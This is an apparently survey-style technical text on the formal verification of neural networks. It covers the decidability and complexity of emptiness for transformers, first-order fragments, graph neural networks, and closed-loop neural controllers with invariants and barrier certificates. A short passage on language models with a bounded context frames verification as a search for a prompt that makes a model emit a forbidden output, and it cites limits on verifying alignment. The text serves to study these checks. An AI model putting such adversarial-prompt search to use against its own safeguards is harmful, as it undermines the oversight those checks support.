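No algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence holds in some finite structure (Trakhtenbrot's theorem), but an algorithm can decide whether it holds in some word. The positions of a word form a single line, so an automaton can check them in order, as in Bollig's proof for linear real arithmetic. The procedure can take longer than any fixed tower of exponentials. Linear temporal logic defines the same sets of words but replaces variables with phrases such as "at some earlier position" and "since". Deciding whether some word satisfies a given temporal formula takes only polynomial memory.

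In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) translated transformers with unique hard attention into temporal formulas. Such a transformer copies lists from single positions instead of averaging, so each layer has a finite set of possible values that doesn't grow with the length of the word. The formula is at most exponentially longer than the transformer's description, so exponential memory is enough to decide emptiness. They also proved that emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two such transformers accept the same words.

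The hardness proof uses tilings with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows. The word gives each tile's column number in binary before the tile, so for N = 4 a row might begin 0000a#0001b#0010a#. An attention head finds the tile below by selecting the most recent earlier position with the same column number, because the score is highest when all N digits agree. A small transformer can therefore check rows of exponential length.

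For every n, the same method produces a transformer of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted word has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 8 this is more than 10⁷⁷, so a tester who tried only inputs of practical length would never see the transformer accept one. Some choices of mask and tie-breaking rule avoid this blow-up in length. If a head can use only earlier positions and always selects the leftmost position with the highest score, the only temporal phrase the formula needs is "at some earlier position", and emptiness is in NEXPTIME.

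A softmax transformer with a causal mask and fixed-width numbers is also decidable. If the program adds up the attention terms from left to right, it only has to store the running totals for each list of numbers that a later position could contain. There are finitely many possible lists and totals, so the transformer is a finite automaton, though it can have doubly exponentially many states. The NEXPTIME bound of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange does not cover this case because their transformers have no mask.

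### Transformers that write out their steps

An encoder has a fixed number of layers, so we can find its output on a particular input by running it. A language model can also write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, and use them as further input before it answers. With no limit on the number of tokens, even its behaviour on a single prompt can be undecidable. The 2023 survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* reported that transformers can simulate Turing machines this way, but the proofs used hard attention.

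*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax attention by simulating counter machines. A counter machine stores a few whole numbers, adds fixed amounts to them and tests whether they are zero. Such machines can compute anything that a Turing machine can. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. If one token stands for "add 2" and another for "subtract 3", a counter that starts at 0 is at 1 after two "add 2" tokens and one "subtract 3" token. Attention can determine this by counting tokens, so the transformer never has to find a particular place on a tape.

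Counting alone is enough for inputs that repeat a single letter. For arbitrary inputs, the transformer also needs information about the distance between positions, without which it cannot even recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues also prove that an idealised learning procedure, trained on all inputs up to a sufficient length, finds a transformer that is correct at every length. The procedure is too idealised for us to use this result to predict what ordinary training will find.

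The table summarises these results for transformers. Except in the row for bounded length, inputs can have any length.

| Attention | Precision | Position information | Deciding whether it accepts any input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hard | Unlimited or logarithmic | Position and triangular number | Undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Softmax or average hard, two layers | Unlimited or logarithmic | None | Undecidable | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
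| Softmax with chain of thought | Unlimited | Relative positions | Undecidable, even for one given input | Jiang and colleagues |
| Any computable kind, length at most n | Any | Any | In NP for n in unary, in NEXPTIME for n in digits | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Softmax or average hard, no mask | Fixed width | Periodic | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Softmax or average hard, no mask | Fixed width | Any | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
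| Unique hard | Unlimited or fixed width | Masks only | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

### A language model with a limited context

A deployed language model has a limited context, which is the number of tokens it can process at once. A vocabulary of 10⁵ tokens and a context of 10⁵ tokens allow about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs. This number is finite, so any property of the model's output is decidable by trying every input, but even the digit classifier's 10¹⁸⁸⁸ pictures were far too many to try. An attacker who controls only the last 20 tokens of a prompt still has 10¹⁰⁰ choices.

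The bounded-length theorem above fits this situation best. It allows any kind of attention, mask or number format. The description of a model with a trillion weights is much longer than a context of 10⁵ tokens, so the NP bound applies rather than the NEXPTIME bound. The certificate is a prompt that makes the model produce a forbidden output. The bound also covers a chain of thought, because the prompt and everything the model writes must fit in the context.

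The problem is also NP-hard for softmax attention. Given a logical formula in 3-CNF, let the tokens be X₁, ¬X₁, X₂, ¬X₂ and so on. One attention layer that weights all positions equally computes how often each token occurs in the prompt. A ReLU network can then check that every clause contains a token that occurs in the prompt, and that the prompt never contains both a variable and its negation. The transformer accepts some prompt exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

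A verifier also has to specify what counts as producing an output. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples at random can produce almost any text. Asking whether it can produce a given text is informative only if the question is restricted to the most probable token at each step or includes a probability threshold.

The undecidability theorems do not apply to deployed models, because the theorems require inputs or chains of thought of unlimited length. The precision they require is less of an obstacle. For a context of 10⁵ tokens, the tiling construction uses triangular numbers up to about 5 billion, which take 33 bits. The theorems for fixed-width arithmetic match the number formats of deployed models, but they allow input words much longer than any context.

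*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the EXPSPACE result among the computational limits on verifying alignment, and notes that it describes the worst case. The result also depends on unlimited input length. In the family of transformers whose shortest accepted words are very long, the shortest word for n = 5 already has more than four billion symbols. If inputs are limited to 10⁵ tokens, such a transformer accepts nothing, and the lower bound no longer applies. This limit holds for the model alone, but not for an agent that can store text outside the context.

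Practical verifiers for transformers don't try to settle every input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that attention multiplies unknown numbers by each other, and that tools often compute loose bounds for it, which leads to frequent false alarms. Liu and colleagues tightened the bounds for most of their test problems, but this took more computing time. Bergsträßer and colleagues still describe transformers as largely out of reach for verification tools, and suggest looking for subclasses that cannot encode large counters.

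## Graph inputs and fragments restricted by the form of the sentence

The positions of a word form a single line, but the atoms in a molecule and the accounts in a payment network connect in more complicated ways. Sentences about these graphs use relations such as P(x, y) for "x has paid y" and F(x) for "x is flagged", instead of arithmetic. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide which of these sentences hold in every finite structure, so a decision procedure has to restrict the form of the sentences it accepts.

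As with numerical properties, a verifier looks for a counterexample. It joins the assumptions about the network to the negation of the property and searches for a model, which is a structure in which the combined sentence is true. A sentence with a model is satisfiable. The combined sentence, including the negated property, has to belong to a decidable fragment.

### Small models

A fragment has the finite model property if every satisfiable sentence in it has a finite model. Such a fragment is decidable because a machine can search for a proof that a given sentence is unsatisfiable while also searching for a finite model, and one of the searches must succeed. If the size of the smallest model also has a known bound, the machine only needs to search for models up to that size.

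In sentences of the Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey class, every "there exists" comes before every "for all", and there are no function symbols. The class has a very low limit on the size of the models that must be checked to decide whether a sentence is satisfiable. In 1930, Frank Ramsey extended Bernays and Schönfinkel's 1928 solution to cover sentences with equality.

For example, let R(x, y) mean that money from account x can reach account y, and assume two rules:

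1. Reaching is transitive: ∀x ∀y ∀z (R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z)).
2. Flags spread with the money: ∀x ∀y (F(x) ∧ R(x, y) → F(y)).

The property to verify is that if money can flow both ways between two accounts, then either both are flagged or neither is. Its negation is

∃a ∃b (R(a, b) ∧ R(b, a) ∧ F(a) ∧ ¬F(b)).

If the combined sentence has a model of any size, we can get a smaller model by keeping only the accounts that serve as a and b. The conditions on a and b stay true, and so do both rules, because deleting accounts can't create a violation. The sentence therefore has a model with at most two elements. There are 4 structures with one element, since R and F each have one entry, and 2⁶ = 64 with two elements, since R has four entries and F has two. A program can test all 68. None of them is a model, because F(a) and R(a, b) force F(b), so the property holds in networks of every size.

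In general, the limit is the number of "there exists" quantifiers plus the number of constants, or 1 if that sum is 0. The class excludes rules such as "every account has an owner", ∀x ∃y O(y, x), because deleting accounts could delete an owner. It also excludes function symbols, because if a sentence mentions owner(x), the program has to keep owner(a), owner(owner(a)) and so on, perhaps without end.

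### Four other decidable fragments

Leopold Löwenheim showed in 1915 that satisfiability is decidable for sentences with **only one-place predicates**. An example is ∀x (B(x) → V(x)) ∧ ∃x (F(x) ∧ ¬V(x)), which means that every business account is verified but some flagged account is not. The three predicates divide accounts into eight types. Because the sentence doesn't use equality, its truth depends only on which types occur, not on how many accounts have each type. A program therefore only has to test the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 nonempty sets of types.

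**Two variables.** A sentence may use each variable repeatedly. For example, the formula

∃y (P(x, y) ∧ ∃x (P(y, x) ∧ ∃y (P(x, y) ∧ F(y))))

means that a chain of three payments leads from x to a flagged account. Erich Grädel, Phokion Kolaitis and Moshe Vardi proved in 1997 that every satisfiable sentence with two variables has a model of at most exponential size. Because such a sentence only ever relates two elements at a time, a few elements of each type can serve as the required partners for all the others.

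**Two variables with counting.** This fragment adds quantifiers such as ∃≥3, "there exist at least three". The sentence ∀x (F(x) → ∃≥3y P(x, y)) means that every flagged account has paid at least three accounts. With counting, the finite model property fails. For example, the fragment can express that every account has paid exactly one account, no account has received money from more than one, and some account has received none. A network of n accounts cannot satisfy all three conditions, because n payments would go out but at most n − 1 would come in. An endless chain of accounts, each paying the next, does satisfy them. Satisfiability in finite structures is therefore a separate problem from satisfiability in general, and it is the one that matters for real networks. *Complexity of the Two-Variable Fragment with (Binary Coded) Counting Quantifiers* proves that both problems are in NEXPTIME.

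**Guarded quantifiers.** Here the number of variables is unlimited, but a relation must connect all the variables in the scope of each quantifier. Let T(x, y, z) mean that x paid y through bank z, and K(z, x) that z has checked the identity of x. The sentence

∀x ∀y ∀z (T(x, y, z) → K(z, x) ∧ K(z, y))

is guarded by T. The rule that reaching is transitive is not guarded, because no single relation in it connects x, y and z. Guarded sentences are decidable because any model of one can unfold into a tree-like structure, which an algorithm can search branch by branch. Grädel proved in 1999 that the time required is doubly exponential, or singly exponential if the number of variables is fixed.

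| Fragment | Example of what it cannot express | Finite model property | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-place predicates | x has paid y | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey | Every account has an owner | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Two variables | Reaching is transitive | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Two variables with counting | Reaching is transitive | No | NEXPTIME-complete |
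| Guarded quantifiers | Reaching is transitive | Yes | Doubly exponential time |

Harry Lewis proved the first two complexity bounds in 1980, and *Two-variable Logic with Counting and a Linear Order* (2016) recounts the history of the next two. The Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey class is easier to decide than its entry in the table if the number of places in each relation has a fixed limit, such as three. A program can then guess a small structure and check the "for all" part, so the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ.

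### How close the undecidable cases are

One more variable makes two-variable logic undecidable. In the sentence that describes tilings of the plane, only the condition that neighbours close up into squares needed more than two variables. It had four, but reusing x brings this down to three:

∀y ∀z (∃x (H(x, y) ∧ V(x, z)) → ∀x (H(z, x) → V(y, x))).

A decision procedure for sentences with three variables would therefore solve the tiling problem. Without this condition, the sentence can be written with two variables and is decidable, but it no longer forces the places to form a grid.

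Allowing equality can also make a decidable class undecidable. Gödel proved in 1932 that an algorithm can decide sentences without equality that have only two "for all" quantifiers, placed next to each other, such as ∀x ∀y ∃z (P(x, z) ∧ P(y, z)), "any two accounts have both paid some account". He wrote the following year that his method would also work with equality, but Warren Goldfarb proved in 1984 that the class with equality is undecidable. Restricting the example to any two *different* accounts requires equality, so it moves the sentence into the undecidable class, although this sentence is itself easy to decide.

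*The Classical Decision Problem*, a 1997 book by Egon Börger, Erich Grädel and Yuri Gurevich, gives the complete classification of these fragments as decidable or undecidable. For sentences without equality or functions, a class defined by its quantifier prefix is undecidable exactly when it allows the pattern ∀∃∀ or ∀∀∀∃, possibly with other quantifiers in between.

### Message passing

A graph neural network takes a graph in which each node has a list of numbers, such as 1 or 0 for each possible colour. In every layer, the network adds up the lists of each node's neighbours, combines the sum with the node's own list using trained weights, and applies an activation function. This is called message passing. Some networks also use a sum over all the nodes, called a global readout. Schwarzentruber (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, lists drug discovery and recommendations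 in social networks among the applications. A network may classify a single node, such as a person, or a whole graph, such as a molecule that may be toxic.

Sälzer (2026), in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, gives an example of a property: the network never accepts a red node that has more than three blue neighbours. A one-layer network that satisfies it computes

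y = clip(4 − number of blue neighbours)

and accepts the node if y ≥ ½. Here clip is the activation function from the recurrent networks above, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. This network accepts exactly the nodes that satisfy ¬∃≥4y (E(x, y) ∧ B(y)), where E means "is a neighbour of" and B means "is blue". The formula belongs to two-variable logic with counting.

Pablo Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that if a graph neural network without a global readout computes a first-order property of nodes, then two variables and counting quantifiers guarded by edges are enough to express that property. They also showed that networks with a global readout can compute every property of nodes that two-variable logic with counting can express.

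Message passing also shares a limitation with this logic. Schwarzentruber compares the molecules dodecahedrane and decaprismane, which both have 20 carbon atoms, each bonded to three others. If a network is given only the carbon skeleton and all the atoms start with the same numbers, they receive the same sums and stay equal in every layer. The network therefore gives the same output for both molecules, however it is trained, and cannot detect the rings of four atoms that only decaprismane contains.

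A network can test whether a node has more blue neighbours than red ones by computing clip(number of blue neighbours − number of red neighbours). No first-order formula can express this property for graphs of every size, so the decision procedure for two-variable logic with counting is not enough to verify networks.

### Which graph networks a machine can verify

The basic problem is to decide whether some graph has a node that the network accepts. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) shows that whether this problem is decidable depends on the activation function and on how nodes exchange information.

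With clip, rational weights and no global readout, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Each layer can produce only finitely many values, however large the graph is. If the weights are multiples of ½ and the inputs are 0 or 1, for example, the first layer can only output 0, ½ or 1. (An irrational weight such as √2 would allow infinitely many values.) A program can therefore translate the network into a formula that compares weighted counts of neighbours, such as "twice as many green neighbours as red ones". It can also replace the graph with a tree, because a node in a network with L layers receives information only from nodes within L steps. Polynomial memory is enough because the program can explore the tree one branch at a time.

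With ReLU, values can grow without limit, and message passing can then multiply. Suppose an account has paid five accounts, three of them flagged, and none of the five has received money from anyone else:

1. The account adds up the flags of the accounts it has paid and gets 3.
2. Each of those five accounts receives this 3 from the payer.
3. The payer adds up the five 3s and gets 15.

A network can combine such steps to test whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, so the problem is undecidable by Matiyasevich's theorem. The construction fails with clip because the 3 in the first step becomes 1. It also fails if information can flow only against the direction of the payments, since the payer then cannot send the 3 back. For ReLU networks with this restriction and no global readout, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

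A global readout allows multiplication even with clip. Suppose each node in group B has edges to n nodes in group A, where n is the total number of nodes in group C, and each node in A has an edge from exactly one node in B. The size of A is then the size of B times the size of C, so two nodes in B and three in C require six in A. A layer that uses both neighbours and the whole graph can check these conditions, which makes the problem undecidable.

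Benedikt, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification*, proved that with clip the problem becomes decidable again if each layer uses either the neighbours or the whole graph, but not both. This covers the usual design, which has a global readout only in the final layer. They give no tight complexity bound. They also proved that a logic in which information flows along edges in only one direction stays decidable when local and global counts mix, a case the 2024 paper had left open.

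Storing numbers in a finite format limits the values each node can have, but there are still infinitely many possible inputs because the graph can have any number of nodes. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) proves the result in its title for networks without a global readout, and the PSPACE upper bound holds for any reasonable activation function. With a global readout, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete (*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, 2025).

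The results with exact arithmetic assume that the nodes have colours from a finite list. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022), by Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange, covers graphs whose nodes can be labelled with arbitrary numbers. It proves that no algorithm can decide whether a network that classifies whole graphs outputs 0 for some graph. The proof translates Post's correspondence problem into systems of linear conditions on the nodes of a graph.

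For networks that classify single nodes, a limit on the number of neighbours restores decidability. If each node has at most three neighbours, a node in a ten-layer network receives information from at most 3,069 others. A program can therefore write the calculation for each possible neighbourhood as a formula of linear real arithmetic. Sälzer proved that this problem is NEXPTIME-complete, using an idea that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proposed. A rational number can have any number of digits, so one node can store two complete snapshots of a Turing machine. The top node of a tree stores the first and last snapshots of a run, each of its two children stores the first and last snapshots of one half, and so on down to single steps. A tree with 20 levels below the top covers about a million steps, and a network can check it with about one layer per level.

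| Numbers and activation | Aggregation | Does the network accept any node? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, clip | Neighbours only | PSPACE-complete | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024 |
| Exact, clip | Neighbours and whole graph, in separate layers | Decidable | Benedikt and colleagues, 2026 |
| Exact, clip | Neighbours and whole graph, in the same layer | Undecidable | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024 |
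| Exact, ReLU | Neighbours only, one direction | NEXPTIME-complete | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024 |
| Exact, ReLU | Neighbours only, both directions | Undecidable | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024 |
| Finite format | Neighbours only | PSPACE-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Exact, clip, any rational inputs, limited number of neighbours | Neighbours only | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer |

### Choosing an approach

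An engineer can first try to rewrite the property so that it fits a decidable fragment. "Money from x can reach y" involves chains of any length, but "within three payments" needs only two variables. The weaker property may be enough in practice. Another option is to drop an assumption that doesn't fit, such as "every account has an owner". This method is sound, because a property that holds without the assumption also holds with it. It is incomplete, because the program may find a counterexample that violates the assumption, so the engineer has to check whether every account in the counterexample has an owner.

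Limiting the graph works well when the application has a natural limit. A carbon atom forms at most four bonds, so a limit on neighbours suits most organic molecules. It suits payment networks less well, because a large shop may have millions of customers. A limit on the number of nodes also gives decidability if the colours come from a finite list, but trying every graph is practical only when the graphs are very small.

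If the graph is fixed and only the numbers at its nodes vary, message passing unrolls into an ordinary feedforward network. The tools for ReLU networks then apply, but the proof covers only that graph. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues verified job schedulers this way.

Someone still designing the network can also use clip instead of ReLU and keep any global readout in its own layer. These choices may reduce accuracy somewhat, but they make the basic problem decidable for coloured graphs of every size.

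Otherwise, a program can test larger and larger coloured graphs, but it stops only if it finds a violation. If an engineer interrupts it after it has tested every graph with up to eight nodes, it has proved the property only for those graphs.

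## Agents that act repeatedly in an environment

A cruise control system measures the distance to the car in front, sets an acceleration, and measures the distance again. Its network may respond sensibly to every input and still cause a crash over many steps, because each action changes the next input. Verifying such an agent means analysing the closed loop, in which the network computes an action from the current state, the environment moves to a new state, and the network receives that state as its next input.

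If the network and the environment are both piecewise linear, it is decidable whether the loop stays safe for k steps, but undecidable whether it stays safe forever, even when the state consists of only two numbers. An engineer can still prove permanent safety for many systems by finding a set of safe states that the loop cannot leave.

### A loop with one number

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. A network with two ReLU units computes the steering correction

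u = −½ max(0, x) + ½ max(0, −x),

which always equals −x/2. Wind adds a disturbance w of at most 0.4 in either direction, so the next position is

x′ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.4.

The vehicle starts at x = 0, and the property is that |x| never exceeds 0.8. Since x′ = x/2 + w, the largest possible |x| is 0.4 after one step, 0.6 after two and 0.7 after three. After k steps it is 0.8(1 − 2⁻ᵏ), which is always below 0.8, so the property holds. But the range grows at every step, so a proof for any fixed number of steps does not cover all the positions the vehicle can reach later.

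### Unrolling the loop

To check k steps, a verifier joins k copies of the network's formula and k copies of the environment's formula, with separate variables x₀, x₁, …, xₖ for the successive states. It then determines whether some starting state and some disturbances make one of these states unsafe. The combined formula stays in linear real arithmetic if linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", describe the environment's response, the starting states and the unsafe states. A pendulum's motion involves a sine, so the verifier needs a piecewise linear approximation or a method that allows a small error.

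The formula's length grows in proportion to k, but the number of activation patterns can grow exponentially. A network with 300 units, unrolled for ten steps, has 3,000 units. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, proved that checking safety for k steps is co-NP-complete, the same complexity as checking a "for all" property of a single network. (This counts each step towards the length of the query.)

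They tested the method on an aircraft that descends towards another one flying 129 to 133 feet below it. Nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units, advise the pilot once a second, and the pilot responds with one of up to three accelerations. The property to verify is that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds. If the aircraft starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, the property holds for every k up to 10. At 22.5 feet per second it fails, because the gap can shrink to 97.7 feet after three seconds. When given the whole problem as one query, the tool settled 110 of 120 cases in under three seconds each. Some cases close to the boundary between safe and unsafe took up to half an hour, and one exceeded the one-hour limit.

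Bounded questions can also alternate quantifiers. For example, one can ask whether, for every action the environment takes in the first step, it has an action in the second step that leads to a given state. Akintunde and colleagues express these questions in a bounded form of computation tree logic, which has operators for "in all continuations after k steps" and "in some continuation after k steps". Verification for this logic is decidable and PSPACE-hard, and the best known upper bound is co-NEXPTIME, the counterpart of NEXPTIME for no-answers. In the hardness proof, the network selects one true-false variable at a time and the environment sets its value, so the alternating quantifiers of a logical formula become successive steps of the loop.

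*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends bounded verification to several agents with recurrent networks, treating the networks' memory as part of the state. One agent, with two recurrent layers of 32 units, controls a simulated lunar lander in wind. Checking the lander's tilt after ten steps took 7 to 9 minutes, compared with 23 to 37 minutes for an earlier method.

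Faster tools compute each step's bounds from the previous step's, but *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, explains that the approximation errors compound. In the lane example, interval bounds treat x and u as independent. They correctly give |x| ≤ 0.4 after one step, but for the second step they add 0.4 for x, 0.2 for u and 0.4 for w, which gives 1.0 instead of 0.6. By the tenth step the bound is 45, although the vehicle is never more than 0.8 from the centre.

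### Why safety for ever is undecidable

Unrolling a loop for more and more steps eventually reveals any violation, but no algorithm can always confirm that a loop is safe, because a loop can simulate a computer. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) proved in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* that repeatedly applying a piecewise linear map to two numbers can carry out any computation.

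The simplest way to see this uses a counter machine, like the proof for transformers that write out their steps. Two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, since one whole number can store several others as exponents, for example as 2ʳ3ˢ5ᵗ. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, encode such a machine with a map that has jumps. The following variant leaves gaps between the codes, so that the map can be continuous. If the machine is in internal state q and its counters contain a and b, let

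x = 2q + 1/2ᵃ and y = 1/2ᵇ.

Adding 1 to a counter halves its fraction, and subtracting 1 doubles it. A counter at zero has the fraction 1, while any other value has a fraction of at most ½, so the map can distinguish the two cases. Take the instruction "in state 3, if b is zero, add 1 to a and go to state 5". It becomes the linear rule

x′ = 10 + (x − 6)/2 and y′ = y.

With a = 2 and b = 0, the machine is at (6.25, 1), and the rule moves it to (10.125, 1), which encodes state 5 with a = 3.

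Each instruction applies in its own region of the plane, and the gaps separate these regions, so a continuous piecewise linear map can apply the right rule in each region and connect the rules across the gaps. A ReLU network can compute any such map. Suppose the network computes this one, and the environment takes the network's output as its next state. If state 0 means that the machine has halted, the loop reaches a point with x ≤ 1 exactly when the machine halts. A procedure that decided whether such loops always keep x above 1 would therefore solve the halting problem.

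Akintunde and colleagues gave a different proof, which stores a Turing machine's tape in decimals with the digits 0, 1 and 2, much as Siegelmann and Sontag stored stacks in base 4. To read the first digit, they use a ReLU network that supposedly rounds any number from 0 up to 3 down to a whole number. Hosseini and colleagues correctly object that no ReLU network can do this, because the rounded value jumps and a ReLU network is continuous. The theorem still holds, because the network only has to handle tape codes. When multiplied by 10, every tape code lies between 0 and 2/9, between 1 and 11/9 or between 2 and 20/9. The gaps between these ranges let a continuous network read the digit, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's encoding.

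The counter encoding requires exact arithmetic, since it stores a counter value of 50 as the fraction 2⁻⁵⁰. A disturbance like the wind in the lane example would destroy the stored numbers after one step. This encoding therefore fails for noisy systems, but that does not prove that their safety is decidable.

### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the starting states and that no single step can leave. If it contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe for ever. In the lane example, the states with |x| ≤ 0.8 form such a set, because the following sentence is true:

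∀x ∀w ((|x| ≤ 0.8 ∧ |w| ≤ 0.4) → |x + u + w| ≤ 0.8).

Half of 0.8, plus 0.4, is exactly 0.8. The sentence contains one copy of the network and only "for all" quantifiers, so an ordinary ReLU verifier can check it in a single query. This check settles the question, which unrolling any finite number of steps could not do.

A property can be true without being inductive. The vehicle never reaches x = 1, but the set of all positions except 1 is not an inductive invariant, because a vehicle at 1.4 would move to 1 if w = 0.3. The verifier would report this step as a counterexample even though the vehicle never reaches 1.4. The engineer has to supply a smaller set, such as |x| ≤ 0.8, that excludes the unreachable positions.

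Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. The first search begins with the starting states and repeatedly adds the states reachable in one more step, stopping when a step adds nothing new. In the lane example, every step adds new states, so the search never stops on its own. The second begins with all permitted states and applies the loop until every remaining state is safe. If the permitted states are those with |x| ≤ 1, the bound on |x| shrinks to 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and so on. After five steps it is 0.80625, which proves |x| ≤ 0.81, but it never reaches 0.8. Both searches would therefore end with "unknown" for the property |x| ≤ 0.8, although the invariant is easy to check once someone proposes it.

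Hosseini and colleagues applied these searches to recurrent networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. The search proved, in under 12 seconds for each of four angle limits, that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole within the limit forever. It found violations for a network with a single layer of 16 units, and it timed out on two of the four limits for a single layer of 32. The physics involves trigonometric functions, which they replaced with piecewise linear approximations, so a proof applies to the real equations only if it also covers the approximation error.

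Finding an invariant is decidable if someone fixes its shape in advance. For the shape |x| ≤ c, the question is whether some c of at most 0.8 satisfies

∀x ∀w ((|x| ≤ c ∧ |w| ≤ 0.4) → |x/2 + w| ≤ c).

This has the form "there exists c such that for all x and w", and c is never multiplied by another variable, so the formula belongs to linear real arithmetic. The only solution is c = 0.8. If the slopes of the invariant's sides are also unknown, the formula contains products of variables and belongs to polynomial real arithmetic, which is still decidable but takes much more computation.

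Some safe piecewise linear loops have no invariant that a formula of linear real arithmetic can define. If every safe loop had one, a program could list all such formulas and check each one, while also unrolling the loop in search of a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the program would decide whether a loop stays safe forever, and that problem is undecidable. The same argument applies to polynomial arithmetic. When a search for an invariant fails, the system may be unsafe, the search may have been too short, or the language may not be able to express a suitable invariant.

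| Question about a piecewise linear loop | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe for k steps? | co-NP-complete | Akintunde and colleagues |
| Does it satisfy a bounded property with alternating "all" and "some" continuations? | PSPACE-hard, in co-NEXPTIME | Akintunde and colleagues |
| Is it safe for ever? | Undecidable from two dimensions | Koiran and colleagues |
| Is a given set, defined by linear inequalities, an inductive invariant? | In co-NP | One block of "for all" quantifiers |
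| Does it have an invariant of a given shape? | Decidable | Linear or polynomial real arithmetic |

### Learned certificates

When a system has many state variables, a useful invariant is hard to guess, so engineers often train a second network to represent one. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most 0 on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones, and no step leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0. The states with B ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant. In the lane example, B(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 0.8 is a barrier certificate and also a small ReLU network.

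A Lyapunov function V proves that a system is stable, meaning that it settles at a target. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step. Without wind, V(x) = |x| works for the lane example, because each step halves it. With wind, |x| is certain to decrease only while it is above 0.8, so a vehicle that starts far from the centre approaches the band |x| ≤ 0.8 but may not settle at 0.

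Blondel and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide stability for two-dimensional piecewise linear maps with jumps. Stability is decidable for a continuous one-dimensional map f with f(0) = 0. The system settles at 0 from every starting point exactly when f(x) and f(f(x)) are both below x for every positive x, and both above x for every negative x.

Training doesn't guarantee that a certificate is correct, so a solver has to check it. If the solver finds a state that violates a condition, the engineer adds that state to the training data and trains again. This cycle may never end, but if the solver accepts a certificate, the proof doesn't depend on how training produced the certificate.

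For physical systems, which move continuously rather than in steps, the last condition concerns the direction in which B changes wherever B = 0. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* explains that a ReLU certificate is linear within each activation pattern, so a verifier can check this condition one pattern at a time. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) found a condition that holds exactly when a ReLU barrier certificate is correct. A solver can therefore prove such a certificate wrong as well as correct, and they believe no earlier method could prove one wrong.

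Network size remains the main obstacle to verification. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that most methods for learned controllers and certificates assume complete knowledge of the system and rely on SMT solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead uses the kind of linear bounds that made ReLU verifiers fast.

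### Proving the physics first

For some systems, control engineers already know an invariant. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how to reuse such knowledge. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving statements about programs that interact with continuous motion. Their method has four steps:

1. An engineer writes a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. For cruise control, full braking is always permitted, and other accelerations are permitted only under conditions on the gap and the closing speed.
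2. The engineer proves with the theorem prover KeYmaera X that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe for ever. This proof uses an invariant and covers the continuous motion between decisions.
3. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the permitted actions.
4. A verifier checks that, for every state in the invariant, the network's action satisfies this formula.

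The question in step 4 involves only the network, without unrolling or differential equations. If the answer is yes, the guarantee from step 2 also holds for the network.

The query usually contains products of variables. For example, a car that closes a gap at speed v and can brake at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to brake, which is 10 m when v is 10 m/s and b is 5 m/s². The query is decidable for ReLU networks and any other network with piecewise polynomial activations. For sigmoid networks the method is still sound, but decidability is an open problem because the sigmoid uses the exponential function.

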